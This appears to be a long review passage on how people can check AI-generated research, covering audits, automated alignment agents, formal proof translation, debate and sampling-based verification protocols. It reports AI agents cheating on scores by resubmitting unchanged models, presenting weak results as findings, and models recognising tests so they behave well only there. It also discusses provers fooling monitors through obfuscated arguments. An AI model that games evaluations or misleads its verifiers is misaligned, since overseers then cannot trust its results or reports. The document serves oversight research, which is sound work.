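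If all n fresh attempts fail, the chance that another attempt would succeed is at most 1 − 0.01^(1/n), with 99% confidence. For 96 attempts this is 4.68%, just below the protocol's limit of 5%. A rare route can still go undetected, since 96 attempts would all fail 38% of the time if each had a 1% chance of success.

None of 96 fresh agents matched the original score in either of two audits on real data. Each audit checked a table of 16 values showing how well different versions of a data-analysis program worked. The original agent started with two of the values, measured eight and predicted six. The fresh agents had only the two starting values, so their failure isn't surprising. When Ning and colleagues let new agents take measurements, 9 of 30 matched the original score in one audit and 16 of 30 in the other, so the original procedure often fails to reproduce the score. In a packing puzzle,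 one fresh agent found two solutions that matched the original score, which refuted the claim of discovery.

The final decision is a short calculation that any reader can repeat from the saved records. But readers have to trust that whoever ran the attempts withheld the right information. The researchers ran the attempts in these audits, and they state that they have issued no formal certificate, which would need an independent authority.

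### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Some research goals already have a score that measures success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests. Each training run takes about 30 minutes on one graphics card, and a separate program scores the resulting model on three to five benchmarks.

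The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. A model that rises from 60% to 80%, where 100% is perfect, gets 0.5. The program then combines the scores with a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. If a method makes no improvement on one benchmark, its overall score is zero, however well it does on the others. Everything here is exact enough to prove, provided the statement being proved also specifies any AI model that grades the answers. Since the target models have public weights and train in half an hour, rerunning the work is simpler than proving it.

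Selection is the harder problem. The reported method is the best of roughly 150 for each behaviour, and the researchers acknowledge that this biases its score upwards. They also searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating and confirmed it in 39. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Each of those scores was genuine, and a valid proof could have been produced for it.

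The best defence in the study was a benchmark that the agents never saw, on which the top method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. The new methods also did better in almost every case when an AI auditor questioned the model over several turns. The agents had to describe each method before seeing its score, and a second AI model compared the description with the code, which guards against one of the most common errors in the studies above.

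The ablations are less convincing. Removing the forum where the agents shared results cut the score from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the literature review cut it from 29.4% to 20.7%. But the intact system's own score differs by six points between the two comparisons, about as much as the forum's apparent effect. Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran each condition once and call the result suggestive. A few more runs could settle whether the effect is real, which a proof that the existing runs were computed correctly would not do.

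These scores do not establish the broader claim that the method makes the model safer. The researchers describe their benchmarks as proxies for how a model behaves in real use, and they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

### Two papers that the original authors rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on questions with no score attached, the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing to answer each question. The original authors then reviewed its paper as they would a conference submission.

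The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed ideas close to the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand. They presented these weak negative results as findings. AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections during the work, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both projects finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

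Proving that every experiment in these papers was computed correctly would not have changed the verdicts. The objections were that the choice of data and experiments was unprincipled, that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence, and that the results were of limited interest. Nobody has a program that can distinguish well-chosen experiments from poor ones.

The reviews covered only two projects, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues released the files from one project so that other experts can judge the work. But few readers of an AI-written paper will have spent months on the same questions, as the original authors had. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that in research that depends on such judgement, serious errors may get past both human and AI reviewers.

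## Research outputs with no exact specification

A developer can make the formal statement behind a benchmark score closely match the claim by fixing the questions, the grader and the averaging rule. But nobody knows how to write a program that tests a claim such as "this training method makes the model more honest".

### The claim and the formal statement

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, divide every check into a claim, an artefact and a verdict. The claim is what the author states. The artefact is what a tool runs, such as a Lean theorem or a statistical script, and the verdict is the tool's output, such as "proof accepted". A reliable tool makes the step from artefact to verdict safe, but it doesn't check whether the artefact matches the claim. In a succinct proof the relation is the artefact, so the soundness guarantee covers only the step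 from relation to verdict.

Eigner and colleagues tried three tools on the sentence "The largest value of f(x) = x e^(−x) on [0, ∞) is 0.37". The true maximum is 1/e, about 0.3679, so the sentence is false if 0.37 is an exact value and true if it is rounded. Only the author can say which reading was meant. The researchers refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one in both Lean and the Wolfram Language, but could settle neither in MATLAB.

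An AI that misreads a claim can write the same wrong statement for every tool, so adding more tools doesn't solve the problem. Eigner and colleagues recommend fixing the list of claims before any tool runs, writing each tool's version from the original wording, translating each version literally back into English, and letting a person choose between the readings of an ambiguous claim. They demonstrated this on only two claims, and one AI wrote all the formal versions, so they don't know how often the method catches a mismatch.

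Mismatches between an informal proof and its formal version occur in practice. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result, which confirmed that the theorem is true but not that the submitted proof is correct.

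They found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, where the formal statement already differs from what many readers would assume. One lemma in the written paper controls a function's derivatives up to order m by using the input's derivatives up to order m + 4. The Lean version needs order m + 5, so it is a weaker result, and its proof is different. Bastounis and colleagues point out that the Lean file therefore doesn't check the written lemma, but they don't claim that the lemma is false. The gap matters little to a reader who only wants to know whether the final theorem is true, provided its formal and written statements match, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to learn from the written argument or build on it.

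Translating whole texts seems to be harder. In 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations. Other AI systems did most of the checking that the translations kept the original meaning. Meta reported 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised, but Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who looked at that book and could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. This is one person's reading of one book, but Lean had accepted all of the code.

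### Is the match undecidable?

Eigner and colleagues conclude that no procedure can decide in general whether a claim and an artefact match. They rely on a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues about a specially constructed family of definitions.

Suppose a textbook takes a polynomial p with integer coefficients and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The identity is trivial, but r is defined only if such an n exists. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so neither the required n nor r exists. Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation into Lean therefore sets r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity even though the textbook's r is undefined.

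Bastounis and colleagues prove that, with nine or more unknowns, no algorithm can tell for every e whether n exists. For any computer program, they can construct a polynomial equation that has a solution for a given value of n exactly when the program stops on that input. The textbook's n therefore exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. No algorithm can decide this for all programs, even if it can look up whether any given program stops on any given input.

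The theorem is correct, but it supports the broader conclusion less well than it seems to, because it is a worst-case result about an infinite family. Similarly, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it stops, yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs do. A typical paper makes only a few dozen claims, most of which refer to things that obviously exist.

The theorem also concerns whether a definition refers to anything, which is separate from whether a translation preserves meaning. A translator could write "such an n exists" into the Lean statement as an assumption still to be proved. Mathematicians can state Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, in Lean without knowing whether it is true. Bastounis and colleagues require a trustworthy translator to produce either a faithful translation or a refusal, and to refuse whenever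 the object doesn't exist. That requirement makes the task impossible. A translator allowed to answer "this depends on an unproved assumption" avoids the problem and still gives the reader the information they need.

The theorem also doesn't show that a person would do better, since people can't settle the hard polynomials either. The 0.37 example is a better reason to involve the author. The text doesn't contain the information needed to choose between the readings, so more computing can't recover it, but the author can supply it in one sentence. Choosing a reading is harder when the author has no exact meaning in mind, as with "more honest".

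### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a May 2026 paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as judging what a paper's results imply, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer.

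Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but almost anyone can recognise one. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically wrong. The researchers give two examples of hard tasks from a plan in which AI agents do alignment research and then estimate how likely it is that the next model is secretly pursuing its own goals.

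Researchers cannot safely test whether a powerful AI would cause serious harm by giving it the chance, so they measure substitutes, such as scores on honesty tests or signals inside the network, and judge how much these reveal. A developer could prove that its model answered 990 of 1,000 test questions honestly, but the proof would not show that the model stays honest when it could gain by lying.

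The chance that several tests all miss the same problem depends on how correlated their errors are. If three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three miss it once in 1,000 cases. But if in 5% of cases the model recognises all three tests and behaves well in them, all three miss it about 5% of the time, which is 50 times as often, and each test can still have a 10% error rate. A program could prove the arithmetic in either calculation, but deciding how much the tests have in common takes judgement.

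The researchers expect AI-written work to make these errors harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Copies of one model also share weights and training data, so their mistakes are more alike than those of separate human teams. In most research, scientists can correct errors over time. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until later experiments and theory led them to abandon the idea. In alignment research, however, the first sign of an error might be the release of a dangerous model.

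Clearly specified tasks can also include decisions that require judgement. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour writes ordinary code, but it also decides which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

### Using checkable research to help with the rest

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them. "Number-go-up" research succeeds if a metric improves. In normal science, evaluators ask whether the data fit a hypothesis or the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasting the distant future, they can do little more than think about the argument. Carlsmith counts a lot of alignment research as normal science and is optimistic that AI can do it safely.

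He thinks this checkable work can then help with the rest. AI agents could study how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't, look for ways to detect deliberate sabotage, and run large numbers of experiments on methods that help people judge work beyond their ability. For example, researchers could take questions with known answers, hide the answers from the judges, and measure whether a method makes the judges more accurate. Everything in such an experiment except the judges' decisions is exact enough for a proof of computation.

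The disagreement is about whether a method that works on questions with known answers will also work where nobody knows the answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* treats this as an unsolved problem, because researchers have to predict an agent's performance on hard tasks without being able to measure it. Carlsmith accepts much of this. He considers it an open question how far the methods can go, and doubts they would let ordinary crowd workers evaluate new research in string theory. His argument is a good reason to do the checkable research first, but it doesn't show that doing so will be enough.

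### Human judgement as an oracle

A proof can include human judgement if the proof system treats the judge as an oracle, a source of answers that a program can query but nobody can write as a program. Suppose a developer wants to show that fewer than 5% of a chatbot's replies in 50,000 conversations were harmful. A program can count the harmful replies and compare the total with the limit, but it needs a human judgement on each conversation. Ideally, an AI prover would predict all 50,000 judgements, and the verifier would need to ask a person about only a few.

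The theorem IP = PSPACE doesn't carry over to this case, because its proof uses the sum-check protocol. In the earlier sum-check example, the sum ran over a, b and c equal to 0 or 1, but the verifier finished by computing g(2, 3, 6). If each of the eight combinations of 0 and 1 labels a conversation, and g includes the judge's opinion of that conversation, the verifier needs the judge's opinion of conversation (2, 3, 6), but there is no such conversation.

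The verifier could define that value as a weighted sum of the eight real opinions, using the multilinear extension. At (2, 3, 6) all eight weights are nonzero. The weight for conversation (0, 0, 0), for instance, is (1 − 2)(1 − 3)(1 − 6) = −10. The verifier would therefore need all eight opinions, or all 50,000 in the larger case. A second sum-check to prove the weighted sum would leave the verifier needing the value at another such point.

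A result relativizes if it still holds when the prover and verifier can both consult the same oracle, whatever the oracle answers. IP = PSPACE does not relativize. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team as claiming that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

If an oracle is itself a polynomial of low degree, a proof can use the fact that it has an answer at every point of the field. In a protocol by Chen and colleagues, the prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier picks a random point, has the prover open both commitments there, and asks the oracle the opened question to check that its answer matches the opened one. This could work for a database encoded as a polynomial, but human judges can't answer questions at random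 points of a field.

For an arbitrary oracle, no single-prover protocol can cover every computation. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved this in 2025, according to Chen and colleagues. Suppose a program reports whether the number of harmful conversations among 50,000 is odd or even, so that changing any one of the oracle's answers changes the report. If the answers are random, the other 49,999 give no information about the altered one. A verifier that checks 1,000 answers therefore has a 2% chance of finding it, and would have to check 25,000 for a 50% chance.

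### Debate between two provers

A second prover removes this obstacle. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AIs defend opposing claims, and a weak verifier decides between them.

Suppose two AIs count the harmful conversations in the same set, and one reports 1,550 while the other reports 2,600. Each then reports separate counts for the first and second halves of the set. The counts must differ in at least one half, so the verifier picks a half where they differ and repeats the question. After 16 rounds the AIs disagree about a single conversation, and a person reads it. Refereed delegation narrows a dispute in the same way, but a computer settles the last step. Debate also works for the odd-or-even report, which a single prover can't prove.

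Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, and that this holds with any oracle. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) describes a later protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras. Under suitable assumptions, this protocol checks any polynomial-time computation with a fixed number of human judgements, however long the computation is.

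Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two AIs with equal abilities and a reason to oppose each other, one of which is truthful. If both AIs report 1,550, there is no dispute, so nobody reads anything. Two copies of one model would have equal abilities but would probably make the same mistakes. A dishonest debater can also build an argument whose flaw is very hard to find, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. An honest opponent can recount half of a list of conversations but may not be able to find the mistake in a long scientific argument.

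According to Hammond and Adam-Day, Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped a weaker AI judge more than advice from a single AI did, but was only slightly better than having the judge work alone. Kenton and colleagues suggested that training the debaters for the task might help. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* also objects that existing debate protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

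### Conclusions that survive some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues keep a single prover and restrict the computation instead. They call a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong.

Suppose that the prover reports 1,550 harmful conversations out of 50,000, or 3.1%. The limit of 5% is 2,500 conversations. Even if 1% of the prover's answers were wrong, which is 500 answers, the true count would be at most 2,050. The verifier therefore only has to establish that no more than 500 answers are wrong. One version of the protocol works like this:

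1. The prover answers all 50,000 questions, puts the questions and answers into a Merkle tree, and sends the root as a commitment.
2. The prover gives a succinct proof that it knows a list matching the root, that the program asks exactly the questions on the list, and that the program accepts when it receives the listed answers.
3. The verifier picks positions at random, and the prover opens them.
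4. A person judges the conversations at those positions, and the verifier rejects if any answer differs from the prover's.

If more than 500 answers are wrong, each random check has a better than 1% chance of finding one. A hundred checks would find at least one on average but would still miss them all up to 37% of the time, while three hundred would miss them all at most 5% of the time. Chen and colleagues use 200 checks at this tolerance and prove only that a false claim fails at least half the time. Their bound is loose, since a false claim would pass 200 random checks at most about 13% of the time.

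The number of checks depends on the tolerance and hardly at all on the total. For 50,000 judgements, a verifier that accepts a 5% chance of missing the errors needs roughly the following:

| Share of wrong answers the conclusion tolerates | Judgements to check |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| None | 47,500 |

At five minutes per judgement, checking 300 takes 25 hours, while checking all 50,000 would take more than 4,000 hours. The saving shrinks when the result is close to the limit. If the prover had reported 2,450 harmful conversations, 50 wrong answers could reverse the conclusion, and the verifier would need about 3,000 checks.

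Some questions depend on earlier answers. A judge might first decide whether a reply contains medical advice and, only if it does, whether the advice is dangerous. One wrong answer can then change which questions come next, so the conclusion must also hold despite those changes. The protocol above needs no extra judgements in this case, but it relies on cryptographic assumptions. Chen and colleagues also give a strict proof, sound against a prover with unlimited computing power, in which the number of judgements grows with the number of levels of dependent questions. In this proof, the prover first sends a checksum of the answers at each level. The checksums prevent it from switching between several nearly correct lists of answers as the verifier's questions arrive.

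All of these protocols assume that the oracle gives the same answer every time, but people don't. Suppose an honest AI agrees with a human judge on 98% of conversations. The chance that 300 random checks all match is then about 0.2%, so the verifier would almost always reject an honest prover. The verifier could allow some mismatches, but a dishonest prover could then hide false answers among them. Audits of benchmark scores have the same problem when human graders disagree.

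### Where checking a sample fails

A long legal contract, one of Chen and colleagues' examples, must be correct in every passage, so checking it is not a robust task. One defective clause out of 50,000 changes the right answer from "correct" to "incorrect", and 300 random checks would find that clause only 0.6% of the time. Checking whether at least 98% of the clauses are sound could be a robust task, but the result would not help a client whose case depends on a defective clause.

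Redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, may make many tasks robust. This works well against random mistakes. If five judges each make an independent mistake 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 0.9% of the time. It works much less well against a dishonest prover, which can choose where to put its false answers. With five answers for each of 50,000 clauses, the prover can pass a defective clause by falsifying three answers out of 250,000.

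A conclusion can also rest on a single judgement that a sample would probably miss. The chatbot result is useful only if the 50,000 conversations resemble those that real users will have. If they don't, the 3.1% may be correct but a poor guide to how the product will behave. The verifier can ask an expert whether the conversations are representative, provided someone has noticed that this matters. Checking more of the other judgements then can't make the conclusion more reliable than the expert's answer.

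The judges may also share an error. Suppose the chatbot gives outdated advice about drug doses in 3% of the conversations, and all the judges learned the same outdated guideline. They mark these replies as harmless, and the AI prover correctly predicts that they will. Every check passes, although the true rate of harmful replies is 6.1%, above the limit. Adding more judges with the same training doesn't help, because the protocol measures whether the prover agrees with the judges and relies on the judges being right. It is therefore much safer for a proof to rely on human judgement for recognising a bus than for tasks that people systematically get wrong.

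### Verifiers that learn

Researchers have also tried training a neural network as the verifier. In the system that Hammond and Adam-Day studied, a strong network acts as the prover, and a weaker, trusted one questions it before accepting or rejecting its claim. The verifier learns from examples with known answers, while the prover learns to make the verifier accept whether or not the claim is true.

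Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a prover and verifier form a valid proof system exactly when they are close to an equilibrium of the game between them. The verifier must choose its strategy first, and that strategy must keep its worst-case error about as low as possible when the prover responds in the way that is best for the prover. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because it lowers the average error on a limited set of examples. They give conditions under which a low average error is enough, but these don't always hold.

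They tested this on Python programs written to solve coding problems. For each problem, they took two human solutions and had a model insert a small bug into one of them, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was the prover, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. The best protocols made the verifier around 11% more accurate than one trained alone. A revised training method then made the lone verifier much more accurate but barely changed the protocols' results, so the first comparison probably overstated the benefit of interaction.

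The experiment was possible because test cases showed which programs were wrong. For fuzzy research questions, the examples would need labels from human judges, and the verifier would learn the judges' errors along with their knowledge.

A learned verifier also gives a much weaker guarantee than a classical one. The error bound of Freivalds' check holds no matter who supplies the matrix and shrinks with every repetition, whereas a learned verifier's accuracy is an average over tasks and provers like those in its training. A stronger prover may find arguments that fool it, and repetition doesn't help if the network consistently misses a particular bug. To look for such failures, Hammond and Adam-Day ran every test case ten times and counted the cases that the verifier got wrong every time. Most of the protocols did better on this measure than the lone verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day still warn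 against treating the method in its current form as a guarantee of safety, and warn that training a prover to mislead a verifier could also make it better at manipulating people.

Self-proving models, which Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum introduced in 2024, keep the verifier as an exact program and train only the prover. The model gives an answer and then proves to the verifier that it is correct. For example, a model might output 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, along with the equation 3 × 30 − 1 × 84 = 6. The verifier confirms the equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers. The equation implies that any common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides 6, so none can be larger than 6.

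Chen and colleagues note that these models keep the usual soundness guarantee but weaken completeness, so a model may fail to prove some true answers. Its success rate is an average over typical questions. For most users this is better than what a learned verifier offers, because a failure leaves them without an answer instead of with a wrong one. However, the method works only on tasks for which someone can already write an exact verifier, which rules out questions such as whether a safety test measures the right thing.
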